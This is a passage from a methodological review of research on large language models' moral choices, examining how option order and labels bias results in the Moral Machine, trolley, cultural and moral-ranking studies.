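| Larger group | 6,256 | 2,086 | +0.50 |
| Humans, not pets | 2,039 | 6,278 | −0.51 |
| Young | 2,071 | 6,385 | −0.51 |
| High status | 6,237 | 2,070 | +0.50 |
| Fit | 6,109 | 2,094 | +0.49 |
| Female | 2,126 | 6,249 | −0.49 |

A model that always answered "Case 1" would save the larger group 75% of the time and choose pets over humans 75% of the time, even though its answers didn't depend on the scenarios. If it always answered "Case 2", it would appear to have the opposite values.

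A weaker lean has a proportionally smaller effect. Let q be the share of answers that name Case 1, whatever it says, and s the share of scenarios in which Case 1 spares a given group. The model spares that group with probability qs + (1 − q)(1 − s) and the other group the rest of the time, so

apparent effect = (2q − 1)(2s − 1)

With q = 0.53 and s = 0.75, the apparent effect is only 0.03. Oh and Demberg attribute Llama-2-7B-chat's preferences to its choosing Case 1 more often, but a bias of this size is too small to account for them if it is the same for every attribute. To explain the preference for men that Ahmad and Takemoto report, which is stronger than 0.1, the model would have to choose Case 1 about 60% of the time in the gender scenarios. That is possible, because 53% is the overall share and the bias could be larger for some attributes than for others. Some of the preferences may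 also have been real.

Two of the additional features were completely imbalanced. Oh and Demberg's counts show that when a scenario set passengers against pedestrians, pedestrians were always in one case and passengers in the other. In the printed example, the car continues straight ahead into pedestrians in Case 1 and hits a barrier in Case 2. (The paper's table lists pedestrians under Case 1, so it seems to count the victims for this feature.) A model that always named the same case would therefore appear to have the strongest possible preference for either passengers or pedestrians.

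This may explain why Takemoto found PaLM 2 and Llama 2 furthest from human judgments. PaLM 2 favoured smaller groups, humans, people of low status, the less fit, women and pedestrians. A lean toward Case 2 would produce all these preferences, and PaLM 2's strongest preference was for pedestrians, where the imbalance was total. Llama 2's preferences mostly ran the other way, as they would with a lean toward Case 1. Ahmad and Takemoto put PaLM 2's effect for group size at −0.3, which a lean alone would produce if the model chose Case 2 about 80% of the time. This explanation is a conjecture, but it should be possible to check it using the scenario generator and results in *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023).

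PaLM 2's stated reasons are at least compatible with an effect of case order. Takemoto asked the model why it had saved less fit people when both groups were the same size, and it often answered that this would result in fewer deaths. It frequently gave the same reason when it had saved the smaller group. These reasons are false, so they cannot explain the choices, but this doesn't show that the order of the cases was responsible.

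### The balanced rerun

Oh and Demberg changed the generator so that each kind of group was equally likely to appear in either case, then tested eight models. With this balance, a model whose choices depend only on content should choose each case about half the time, however strong its preferences.

Two versions of OLMo, a small open model, were far from this. One chose Case 2 in 99.0% of trials and the other in 95.8%. Most of their effects were close to zero, as expected of models that choose by case. Oh and Demberg report one exception, a marked preference for passengers. The first version chose Case 1 in only 237 of about 25,000 scenarios that set passengers against pedestrians. It spared the passengers in all 237, but on these counts the effect is only about 0.02.

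The larger models chose the two cases more evenly. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, chose Case 1 in 46.0% of trials and Case 2 in 52.8%, while GPT-3.5 chose them in 46.3% and 48.7%. Both models and GPT-4 still had preferences on several attributes, but many of these differed substantially from the ones Takemoto had reported.

GPT-4 was less even than the other two, choosing Case 1 32.8% of the time and Case 2 59.4%. Excluding invalid answers, it chose Case 2 about 64% of the time, a bias of 0.29 toward that case. In the original unbalanced scenarios, this bias would by itself produce an effect of about −0.14 for fitness, a slight preference for saving less fit people. Ahmad and Takemoto found an effect of about −0.1 in the GPT-4 models and noted that people prefer to save fitter people. The models' apparent preference may therefore come from the unbalanced design. In the balanced data, Oh and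 Demberg found it hard to say that the models had any preference on fitness.

### Swaps on the balanced scenarios

Oh and Demberg then tested four open models on the balanced scenarios with 16 versions of the prompt. The table below gives the percentage of answers that differed from those to the original prompt. The separator column covers two nearly meaningless edits, which put a double bar or three hash marks between the instruction and the cases.

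| Model | Separators | Label swap | Content swap | (A)/(B) labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25.4 and 21.7 | 65.0 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.5 and 12.3 | 10.0 | 78.2 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.2 and 28.5 | 38.8 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.9 and 11.4 | 36.7 | 19.3 | 19.8 |

These numbers must count changes in the text a model chose, not in the label. Oh and Demberg say that a robust model would score 0% in every cell, but a model that always saves the same people must change its label after a content swap. The results also fit this reading. If the numbers counted label changes, Llama-3.1-70B would have kept the same label in 81% of scenarios after the swap, even though it chose the two cases about equally often and had clear preferences between the groups.

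The rates also exclude invalid answers. This matters most for Llama-2-7B, which gave so many that the scenarios it validly answered under both prompts may not be typical.

Oh and Demberg didn't repeat identical prompts, so their study doesn't measure how often answers change by chance, as they can at the temperature of 0.6 it used. The separator edits provide a rough estimate. The rate at which answers changed after those edits includes both chance and any effect of the punctuation, so the rate from chance alone is probably no higher.

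Swapping the content raised Llama-3.1-70B's rate of changed answers about 8 percentage points above this floor, and swapping the labels raised it about 25. The excess over the floor equals the average squared bias, so these figures correspond to typical biases of about 0.3 and 0.5. Llama-3-8B changed its answer in 43.1% of scenarios after the content swap, but it also did so in 28% after a change of punctuation. The content swap therefore added about 15 points, and the 43.1% figure alone would greatly exaggerate the effect of order.

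Swapping the labels had no added effect on Mistral-7B's answers, while swapping the content changed 78.2% of them. This suggests that the model mostly chose by the line an option appeared on. Oh and Demberg interpret the result as a preference for a particular label, but such a preference would have shown up in the label swap too. Zhou and colleagues found that Mistral-7B leaned toward following letters on the MoralChoice scenarios, where the labels were A and B. The two results may differ because of the labels, the task or the version of the model.

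### Why the label swap affected Llama-3.1-70B more

Swapping the labels changed nearly twice as many of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as swapping the content, so neither a habit of choosing a particular line nor a habit of choosing a particular label can explain the results alone.

Oh and Demberg suggest that the layout was unfamiliar. Text rarely puts Case 2 before Case 1, so a model may match the answer "Case 1" to the first line even when that line has another label. It would then name the case it did not prefer. But when one case killed a group and the other spared it, Llama-3.1-70B was right in 99.97% of scenarios with Case 2 printed first, so it could match labels to texts in this layout, at least when the choice was easy. Its accuracy fell from 97.7% to 79.2% with (B) printed before (A), so unfamiliarity is a better explanation for that format.

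Two opposing biases could also produce the pattern, as they may have done in Llama-2-7B. After a content swap, each text changes both line and label, so a bias toward the label "Case 1" and a bias toward the last line partly cancel. After a label swap, only the label of each text changes, so the label bias shows in full. In the label-swapped layout, opposing biases should make the model choose one case much more often than the other, while mismatched labels should leave the split fairly even. Oh and Demberg give Llama-3.1-70B's split only for the original layout, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

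### What survived

Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". This is clearly right for Llama-2-7B-chat, since new labels alone reversed its apparent values, but it goes too far for the larger models.

They also tested sets of roughly 1,000 scenarios in which the groups differed in only one attribute. For each edit, they compared the answers to the original, the edited version with "Case" labels and the edited version with (A) and (B). They counted a flip if the three answers did not all agree. The table gives Llama-3.1-70B's flip rates in percent.

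| Attribute | Double-bar separator | Content swap | Label swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 5.3 | 4.3 | 54.0 |
| Group size | 9.6 | 16.2 | 73.0 |
| Social status | 36.6 | 38.7 | 76.8 |
| Age | 49.7 | 72.5 | 80.3 |
| Gender | 63.8 | 76.4 | 88.8 |
| Fitness | 47.0 | 78.2 | 80.2 |

If a model chose between the two options at random, its three answers would be inconsistent 75% of the time. Oh and Demberg compare Llama-3-8B's results on these scenarios with 50%, which makes that model look more random than it was. Judged against 75%, Llama-3.1-70B firmly preferred humans to pets, even after the content swap, and fairly firmly preferred larger groups. Its answers on age, gender and fitness were no more consistent than chance after the swap. On social status, the content swap changed its answers little more than adding a separator did, so the order of the texts wasn't the main source of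 instability there.

Swapping the labels flipped the model's choice in 54% of the scenarios with humans and pets, which is the strongest evidence against even its firm preferences. But these flips can't show that the model had no preference for humans, because they include failures in the layout with (B) before (A), where it also made many mistakes on questions with an obvious answer.

Oh and Demberg also report that Llama-3.1-70B gave the same answer to all 16 prompts in only 12.6% of scenarios. This test is very strict, because if every scenario had the 11% noise floor suggested by the separators, even a model whose choice probabilities never changed with the prompt would give 16 identical answers only about 38% of the time. The prompts clearly had an effect, but random variation could explain part of the inconsistency.

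GPT-4's preference for humans over pets is too strong for the unbalanced design to have created it. Ahmad and Takemoto report an effect above 0.9, so the model saved the humans in more than 95% of these scenarios. Humans were in Case 1, the less common position, about a quarter of the time. Even if every failure occurred there, GPT-4 still saved them in at least 80% of those cases. A preference for one case alone could not have produced an effect much above 0.5. The same calculation does little to rule out the design as the cause of weaker effects, such as those for fitness.

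Oh and Demberg did not run the swaps on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and all the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. Their results show a flaw in the design and severe order effects in some small models, but not how strongly order affects current models on these scenarios.

### Moral Machine studies in 2026

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). For each configuration, it combined the nine effects into a single distance from human preferences. This distance fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in size, although size explained only half of the variation.

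The paper refers readers to the 2024 study for the method of generating scenarios. It reports no swap test and no correction for the imbalance. It cites Oh and Demberg only when noting that other ways of prompting might change the numbers, though probably not the direction of the trend.

That expectation may be right, but the distance can also measure a preference for one case. In a balanced design, a model with no moral preferences would have effects of zero, which is a distance of about 1.1 or 1.2 from the human values. Takemoto's fitted line puts a model with one billion parameters further away, at about 1.4. Such small models may have preferences that conflict with human ones, but a habit of choosing one case could have the same result if the scenarios were still unbalanced. A model that always chose the same case would be at a distance of about 2. If larger models lean less toward one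 case, their distance will shrink even if their moral preferences are no closer to human ones. A rerun with balanced scenarios would show how much of the trend remains.

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, adapted the task to robots that must decide whom to help first. For example, a hotel robot must choose between helping three wheelchair users escape a fire and helping one. They collected 57,600 decisions from four models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. In three of the four prompt types, they also told the model that it was in the matching country (the United States, China, Japan or Mexico). They then checked whether the models favoured larger groups, younger people and people of higher status more strongly in countries where the Moral Machine had found stronger preferences. Overall, the models' ranking of the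 countries barely matched the human ranking.

Option A was always the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status. To allow for a possible bias towards A, Ng and Kasneci adjusted the results after collecting the answers. They reduced the share of A answers in every cell (one model answering one prompt in one language) by 5 percentage points, and then by 10, to a minimum of zero. Agreement with the human ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1, hardly changed. It was 0.086 before the adjustment, 0.087 with the 5-point reduction and 0.082 with the 10-point reduction. The order of the countries stayed the same.

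The correction could not have reversed the order of any pair, because it subtracts the same number from every share; at most, it could create a tie if both shares reached zero. The stability of the ranking is therefore no evidence that position bias was harmless. Suppose a model chooses A 70% of the time in English and 60% in Japanese, with a bias of 0.3 toward the first option in English and none in Japanese. Using both orders equally would have given an English share of 55%, below the Japanese one, whereas a uniform correction of any size could not put Japanese ahead.

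The correction tests only whether a small, uniform bias could have changed the results that depend on the level of the shares. The 5-point reduction moved only 6 of 576 cells from favouring A to favouring B, and the 10-point reduction moved 16. But a 10-point reduction allows for a bias of only 0.2, less than GPT-4's 0.29 in Oh and Demberg's balanced test. The correction also assumes that the bias favours A, so it makes the error worse if a model leans toward the last option.

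Ng and Kasneci also point out that the models always chose B in 64 of the 302 cells where their answers never varied. This rules out a habit of always saying A, but a position bias could still have decided the closer dilemmas or been stronger in one language than another. They leave full counterbalancing to future work, though they could have done it without extra runs by reversing the options in half of each cell's 100 runs.

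## Order checks in trolley, culture and everyday-conflict studies

Most research on models' moral choices focuses on questions such as whose lives a model would save or which culture's advice it prefers. Some of these studies also check whether option order distorts their main results, and several report that it hardly matters. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, in which some models changed their choice in more than half of the scenarios. The findings differ partly because not all of the checks compare a model's answers to the same dilemma in different orders.

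### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, gave 19 models short dilemmas based on the Moral Machine, in which a car is about to kill one of two parties, such as a boy or an elderly man. The prompt lists the parties as two bullet points without letters or numbers. It ends with an unfinished sentence about whom the car should save, so the model answers by naming a party. The researchers wrote 460 scenarios in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate and presented each in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts.

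The check can detect position bias but not label bias, because the options have no labels. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model chose the same party in both orders, and each model's distance from human preferences. The distance combines six attributes (species, number, gender, age, fitness and status) and can range from 0 to about 2.45.

| Model | Same choice in both orders (%) | Distance from humans |
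|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 99.5 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2 | 1.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.0 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 98.6 | 1.20 |
| GPT-4 | 98.3 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | 97.7 | 1.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.3 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 97.1 | 0.77 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 96.7 | 1.07 |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 96.6 | 1.08 |
| Llama 2 7B | 96.3 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.1 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B | 95.8 | 0.56 |
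| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.1 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.1 | 0.96 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 94.7 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.1 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3 | 87.1 | 0.64 |

Eighteen of the 19 models kept their choice in at least 94% of scenarios when the option order changed. GPT-3, the oldest of the OpenAI models, changed its choice most often, in 12.9% of scenarios. The researchers ran every model at temperature zero, where even a slight position bias can reverse a close decision. The low flip rates therefore mean that the models had a very weak position bias, few close decisions, or both.

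The more consistent models also tended to be further from human preferences, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 between the two columns. GPT-4o Mini was the most consistent and the furthest from human preferences. Jin and colleagues attribute this distance to the model applying each preference almost without exception, where people are divided. For example, it always saved humans over pets. Option order has little effect on a model's choices when its preferences are this firm.

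Order effects could also have moved the less consistent models closer to people's preferences. When a model's choice flips with the order, the scenario counts once for each party, which moves the model's measured preferences toward 50%. But this shift is at most half the flip rate. For Llama 3.1 70B, it averages no more than about 2.5 percentage points per scenario, too little to explain why the model saved the higher-status person only 65.7% of the time.

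A single average per model can hide larger effects for particular attributes or languages. If the six attributes had equal numbers of scenarios, Llama 3.1 70B's flip rate of 4.9% could mean that it flipped on 29% of the scenarios for one attribute and on none of the others. Similarly, a model might flip rarely in English but often in Lao. The table also doesn't show whether the flips favoured the first line or the last.

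Refusals may make the newer models look more consistent across option orders than they are. GPT-3 refused 12.1% of the time, and newer models refused much more often. The newer models readily chose between humans and pets or between more and fewer lives, but avoided sensitive comparisons such as gender. Jin and colleagues don't say how the order check treats refusals. Leaving them out would make the newer models' scores depend more on the comparisons they answered readily, while counting two refusals as the same choice would raise the scores directly.

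Rewording the opening sentence changed choices more often than swapping the order of the parties in the two models with figures for both. Jin and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and 70B five paraphrases of the sentence in 14 languages. Any two paraphrases led to different choices about 19% of the time, while swapping the order changed choices 5% of the time on average.

### Equal shares for three options

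Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, tested whether five OpenAI models could follow a moral policy stated in the prompt. They used four dilemmas. Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife, Monica whether to give a friend undeserved first authorship of a paper, Rajesh whether to rent a room where he would have to hide that he eats meat, and Timmy whether to leave a security bug unfixed to officiate at a wedding. The model could answer that the person should act, that they should not, or that it couldn't decide.

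Rao and colleagues presented the three options in all six possible orders at temperature zero. They report that the models chose the first, second and third options about 33% of the time each. They conclude from this that there was no significant position bias and that shuffling the options was unlikely to change the models' answers drastically.

The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. Suppose a model always picks the first option on one dilemma, the second on another and the third on a third dilemma. Each position gets exactly a third of its answers overall. But each answer text appears in each position in two of the six orders, so the model picks each of the three answers twice on every dilemma, and its choices show no stable preference on any of them.

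Equal shares rule out a strong pull toward the same position on every dilemma. If a model took the first option 10% of the time regardless of content and otherwise followed content, it would choose the first option in 40% of its answers.

But a model can choose each position equally often without considering the dilemma. GPT-3 almost always answered that the person should act, whatever the policy said, and followed the policies only about as often as chance would predict. The affirmative answer appeared equally often in each position, so each position received about a third of GPT-3's answers.

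Some answers did change with option order in Rao and colleagues' results. Without a policy in the prompt, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave the same answer in all six orders for eight of the 12 model-dilemma pairs. On Monica's dilemma, GPT-3 gave its most common answer in only three of the six orders. On Timmy's dilemma, GPT-4 gave the same answer in four or five orders. The other two models were less consistent.

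The scores for following a policy are further evidence of order effects. Each score for one dilemma, one type of ethical theory and one level of detail appears to cover 12 prompts: a policy and its opposite, in six orders each. If order never mattered, the model would get each policy right in all six orders or in none, so the score could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Many scores fall between these values, such as 58.33% (7 out of 12), and for each of them at least one answer must have changed between orders. The table counts these in-between scores for the Heinz, Monica and Rajesh dilemmas.

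| Model | Scores showing a change between orders, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13 |
| text-davinci-002 | 13 |
| text-davinci-003 | 11 |
| ChatGPT | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 2 |

These counts are minimums, because a score of 50% can also come from three right answers for each policy. But most of the scores are only one or two prompts away from 0%, 50% or 100%, so each may reflect only a few changed answers. Some of those changes may also be random, since models can vary a little even at temperature zero. It is safest to conclude that order or noise changed at least some answers in four of the five models on many of the policies, and that GPT-4 was much steadier.

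Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, gave the same dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B in several languages. When the prompt contained no policy, they ran each of the six option orders five times. Repeats like these can show how much answers vary when the order stays the same, a baseline the original study lacked.

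### Ten cultures and a pooled statistic

*CCD-Bench* showed each of 2,182 dilemmas to each of 17 models only once, which produced 36,977 valid choices out of a possible 37,094. The benchmark can test whether answers favour some of the ten positions, but each model saw only one order per dilemma, so it can't measure a flip rate.

The benchmark rotates its options using a ten-by-ten Latin square. Each row of the square is one order of the options, and each culture appears once in every row and column. If position has no effect, the models' choices of a given culture should be spread evenly over the ten positions.

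The benchmark measures departures from an even spread with two statistics:

χ² = sum over positions of (O − E)² / E

V = √(χ² / (N(k − 1)))

O is the number of choices at a position, E is the number expected if all positions were equal, N is the total number of choices and k is the number of positions, here ten. The chi-square statistic, χ², grows with both the number of choices and the size of the bias. Cramér's V removes the effect of the number of choices. It is 0 when every position gets the same share and 1 when a single position gets every choice.

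If a model takes the first option regardless of its content in a fraction f of the dilemmas and ignores position in the rest, V equals f. *CCD-Bench* treats values below 0.10 as negligible. At that limit, such a model would take the first option regardless of its content in a tenth of the dilemmas, and would choose it 19% of the time overall instead of the 10% expected without position bias.

The benchmark's V values for individual cultures range from 0.051 for Nordic Europe to 0.088 for Eastern Europe. Nine of the ten cultures were selected most often when listed first, and that position accounted for up to 15.6% of a culture's selections. The exception was Nordic Europe, which was selected slightly more often in fourth position (12.7%) than in first (11.4%).

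These differences are large enough to matter for the less popular cultures. Models chose the Eastern European answer 5.6% of the time overall. The first position accounted for 15.5% of those choices and the eighth for 6.4%, so models chose this answer in about 8.7% of the dilemmas where it came first and 3.6% of those where it came eighth. Unpopular answers may show the largest effect because choices made by position are spread equally across all ten cultures, and so make up a larger share of the choices for a culture that models rarely prefer for its content.

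*CCD-Bench* defines a bias score for individual models but reports position results only for all 17 combined. Pooling lets opposite biases cancel out and dilutes a bias that only one model has. If one model always took the first option and the other 16 ignored position, the first position would get 15.3% of all answers and V would be 1/17, or 0.059, which is negligible by the benchmark's standard.

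No model in the study always took the first option. Such a model would choose each culture about 10% of the time, and every model chose the Nordic answer at least 16.1% of the time. A few models could still have a weaker position bias. Cohere's command-r had the lowest Nordic share and spread its choices almost evenly over the ten cultures. This may reflect broad preferences, but a partial position bias would also even out a model's choices, and the pooled figures are consistent with both explanations.

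### Verdict first or explanation first

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report a 7.5% flip rate for small edits to everyday conflicts, but none of the edits rearranged the five possible verdicts. The main prompt always lists the verdicts in the same order, starting with the narrator being at fault and ending with there being too little information to judge. The study's 129,156 judgments of edited stories therefore can't show whether a different order would have changed the results.

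One of the study's other comparisons changes the order of the model's output. The standard prompt asks for a verdict and then an explanation, and the alternative asks for the explanation first. Another comparison moves the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate message that sets the model's task. The table compares the flip rates on 100 unedited stories with the noise floor, in percent.

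| Model | Noise floor | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 21 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 13 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 27 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 30 | 21 |
| All four | 8.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

Asking for the explanation first changed more than a fifth of the verdicts, well above the noise floor in most models. Claude's result is less certain because, with 100 stories, the margin of error on 13% is about 7 points. The change in instructions is harder to interpret because the system-prompt version also shortens the verdict definitions, which may have contributed to GPT-4.1's 39%.

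The comparison with the noise floor also isn't quite fair. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose the stories so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts appeared equally often. In half the sample, it had therefore blamed everyone or no one, which are the least stable verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, which is the most stable verdict. Repeated runs would probably have disagreed more often on the balanced sample too, so the excess over the noise floor is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

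Across a larger sample of 1,200 original and edited stories, balanced in the same way, the structured prompts agreed on only 67.6% of verdicts. Four models built to reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, were not much steadier and had an overall flip rate of 19.4%. Even allowing for the difficult sample, the task's layout seems to matter much more than the small edits.

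The study also gave models the story alone, without instructions or a list of verdicts, and had a second model classify the responses. The share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many responses gave no verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the drop to the lack of instructions to judge, which is plausible because the free responses were mostly supportive advice. But the list had always put blaming the narrator first, so a bias toward the first option could have contributed to the difference. Shuffling the list would test for that bias.

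The size of the change is also uncertain, because the classifier's labels matched one human rater's on 47.5% of a validation sample and the other's on 55.9%.

### Why the trolley flip rates are so low

The position shares in Rao and colleagues' study and the pooled V in *CCD-Bench* can be close to their unbiased values even if many individual choices depend on order, so they don't conflict with the high flip rates found elsewhere. Unlike those two studies, Jin and colleagues measured flips, and they found choices to be much more stable than other studies did for models with the same names. Llama 2 13B kept its choice in 97.7% of their trolley scenarios, but in 18.7% of Zhou and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios after a content swap. Mistral 7B changed its choice in 2.7% of the trolley scenarios, compared with 78.2% in Oh and Demberg's test.

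Differences in model strength can't explain these gaps, because both sides of each comparison use the same model or a close version of it. Model size had only a small effect in Jin and colleagues' study. Consistency rose from 95.1% to 99.2% between the smallest and largest Gemma 2 models, but fell by a percentage point between the smaller and larger Llama 3.1 models.

The way the models answer is a more likely cause. In the other two studies, the model had to choose an option and give its label. In the trolley prompts, it named the boy or the elderly man directly, so it couldn't mismatch labels and people or favour a particular label. But removing labels is probably not enough, because GPT-3.5-turbo still changed its choice in 28% of Zhou and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios when it repeated the action instead of giving a letter. The trolley options were also much simpler, usually a few words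 that differed in one main attribute, while Oh and Demberg's scenarios described whole groups and what would happen to them.

Simple options may make it easier for a model to apply a firm preference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of everyday conflicts offers some support for the idea that firm preferences resist irrelevant changes. They had each model judge 200 stories 15 times. Stories whose verdicts varied more across these runs were also more likely to get a different verdict after the story was edited, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The edits changed the story rather than the order of the options, so the result supports the explanation only by analogy.

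A dilemma that divides people can be an easy choice for a model. For example, a model that always chooses the younger person will save a boy over an elderly man whichever option comes first. Adding labels to Jin and colleagues' scenarios and changing nothing else would help to separate the effect of labels from the effect of simple options. The simplicity of the options would be the better explanation if Mistral 7B's flip rate stayed near 3%, and the labels would be if it rose toward 78%.

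## Reversed pairs and the ranking of moral principles

A flip rate treats each dilemma separately. But if a model weighs moral considerations against each other, its choices should also be consistent across dilemmas, and option order can disrupt that consistency. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues tested whether the choices of five models fit any ranking of moral principles, and whether that ranking stays the same when the two options in every question are swapped.

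### Seven principles in 21 pairs

The principles come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that treats a small set of moral concerns as universal. The study used seven: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each story describes a violation of one principle in a single sentence, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows (physical care) or a student copying a classmate's exam answers (fairness). Wasson and colleagues built six blocks of seven stories, ranging from the most to the least severe according to human ratings. Each block gave 21 pairs, for a total of 126.

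The model had to choose whether "Situation 1" or "Situation 2" was morally worse and answer only with a number. Each pair appeared in both orders, but the labels stayed in place, so the comparison can't separate position bias from label bias.

Instead of sampling answers, the researchers read the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token, the unit of text that a model predicts. This ruled out Anthropic's Claude models, which don't give access to those probabilities, and required turning reasoning off for every model. Testing five models on six blocks in two orders produced 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities.

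### Three tests for a ranking

A model's choices are transitive if, whenever it judges X worse than Y and Y worse than Z, it also judges X worse than Z. Suppose a model must choose a military target. Hitting A would make civilians watch soldiers die, hitting B would destroy an ally's tank, and hitting C would destroy a religious site. If the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking fits its choices, even though it could give a sensible reason for each one.

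Because the study measures probabilities, it needs a rule for how much inconsistency to allow. It applies three tests:

- The majority test asks for one ranking in which the model picks the higher-ranked violation as worse at least 50% of the time in every pair.
- The 90% test asks for the same thing with a threshold of 90%.
- The mixture test asks whether the probabilities could come from a model that draws a ranking at random each time, from some fixed set of odds, and answers by it.

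A set can pass the majority test and fail the mixture test, or the reverse. If a model always judges X worse than Y and Y worse than Z, but judges X worse than Z only half the time, the ranking XYZ passes the majority test. No mixture of rankings fits, because every ranking with X above Y and Y above Z also has X above Z. If the three probabilities are instead 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the majorities form a circle, so no ranking passes the majority test. But a mixture does fit, because a model that used the ranking XYZ 40% of the time and YZX, ZXY and ZYX 20% each would produce these probabilities.

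The table shows how many of its 12 sets each model passed.

| Model | Majority | 90% | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' moral choices have only a partial and unstable structure. However, the majority test is demanding, because a set fails if even one of its 35 possible triples of principles is circular. Across all 60 sets, the paper lists 39 circular triples out of 2,100, or about 2%, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Fifteen of the 24 failed sets had only one circular triple, so moving a single pair across the 50% line would have restored a ranking.

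The mixture test is even stricter for a model with firm preferences. At least three of the eight sets that passed the 90% test failed it, although sets that pass the 90% test can break the three-item rule only slightly. For example, a set fails the mixture test if X beats Y and Y beats Z every time but X beats Z only 95% of the time. The paper does not state how large a departure from the rule was tolerated.

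A model could also pass all three tests without weighing the principles. If the prompts printed the principles in the order of a fixed list, always answering "1" would reproduce that list as the model's ranking. The paper calls transitivity necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values.

### What changed when the pairs were reversed

Reversing the pairs changed whether a set passed the majority test in 8 of the 30 combinations of model and block, and whether it passed the mixture test in 5. In 26 of the 30, it changed the ranking, whether a ranking existed, or which triples prevented one.

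Grok's fourth block shows how large the change could be. Rank 1 is the worst violation.

| Violation | Rank, original order | Rank, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Swerving to run over a squirrel (physical care) | 1 | 6 |
| Eating pizza off a dead body (sanctity) | 2 | 7 |
| Telling a girlfriend she must convert (liberty) | 3 | 5 |
| Cheating strangers at cards (fairness) | 4 | 4 |
| Ignoring a parental curfew (authority) | 5 | 2 |
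| Canceling a blind date on sight (emotional care) | 6 | 1 |
| Sponsoring a rival team's bake sale (loyalty) | 7 | 3 |

In the original order, Grok treated running over the squirrel as the worst of the seven. With the pairs reversed, it ranked this act second-least bad, below the bake sale. The two rankings disagree on 18 of the 21 pairs, and on each of those 18, Grok favored the same option number in both orders.

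Some of the 26 cases differ from this one, because any difference in a seven-place ranking counts. The paper's block-by-block results can be used to divide the cases more finely.

| Effect of reversing the pairs | Cases | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranking | 2 | GPT-5.2 |
| No ranking in either order, same circular triple | 2 | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek |
| Ranking changed in 1 to 3 of 21 pairs | 7 | GPT-5.2 (3), DeepSeek (4) |
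| Ranking changed in 17 to 20 of 21 pairs | 5 | Grok (2), Gemini (2), Llama 4 (1) |
| Ranking in one order only | 8 | Grok (3), Gemini (2), Llama 4 (2), DeepSeek (1) |
| No ranking in either order, different circular triples | 6 | Llama 4 (3), Gemini (2), Grok (1) |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek had a ranking in both orders in nine cases. Reversal changed the ranking in seven of them but flipped only 13 of the 189 pairs, or 7%. A ranking stays the same only if all 21 of its pairs do, so if each pair had an independent 7% chance of flipping, 78% of rankings would change. The headline figure of 26 in 30 therefore greatly exaggerates the effect of order on these two models. Some of the small changes may also come from pairs near 50%, where a slight bias or variation between calls to a commercial model could flip the result. Wasson and colleagues assume that identical prompts return identical probabilities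 and report no noise floor.

Across Grok, Gemini and Llama 4, five cases had a ranking in both orders, and 95 of their 105 pairs (90%) were reversed. No plausible noise floor could explain a rate that high. It excludes cases without both rankings, so it isn't an overall flip rate for these models.

### A puzzle in the large reversals

The original rankings of Grok, Gemini and Llama 4 look like judgments about content. Grok's ranking in the fourth block agrees with GPT-5.2's on 20 of 21 pairs, and GPT-5.2 kept its ranking in both orders. In the fifth block, Gemini's original ranking is identical to GPT-5.2's. The reversed order almost reverses these rankings. The three models produced eight rankings in the reversed order, and physical harm came fifth or lower in all eight. In the study's other 28 rankings, it came first or second.

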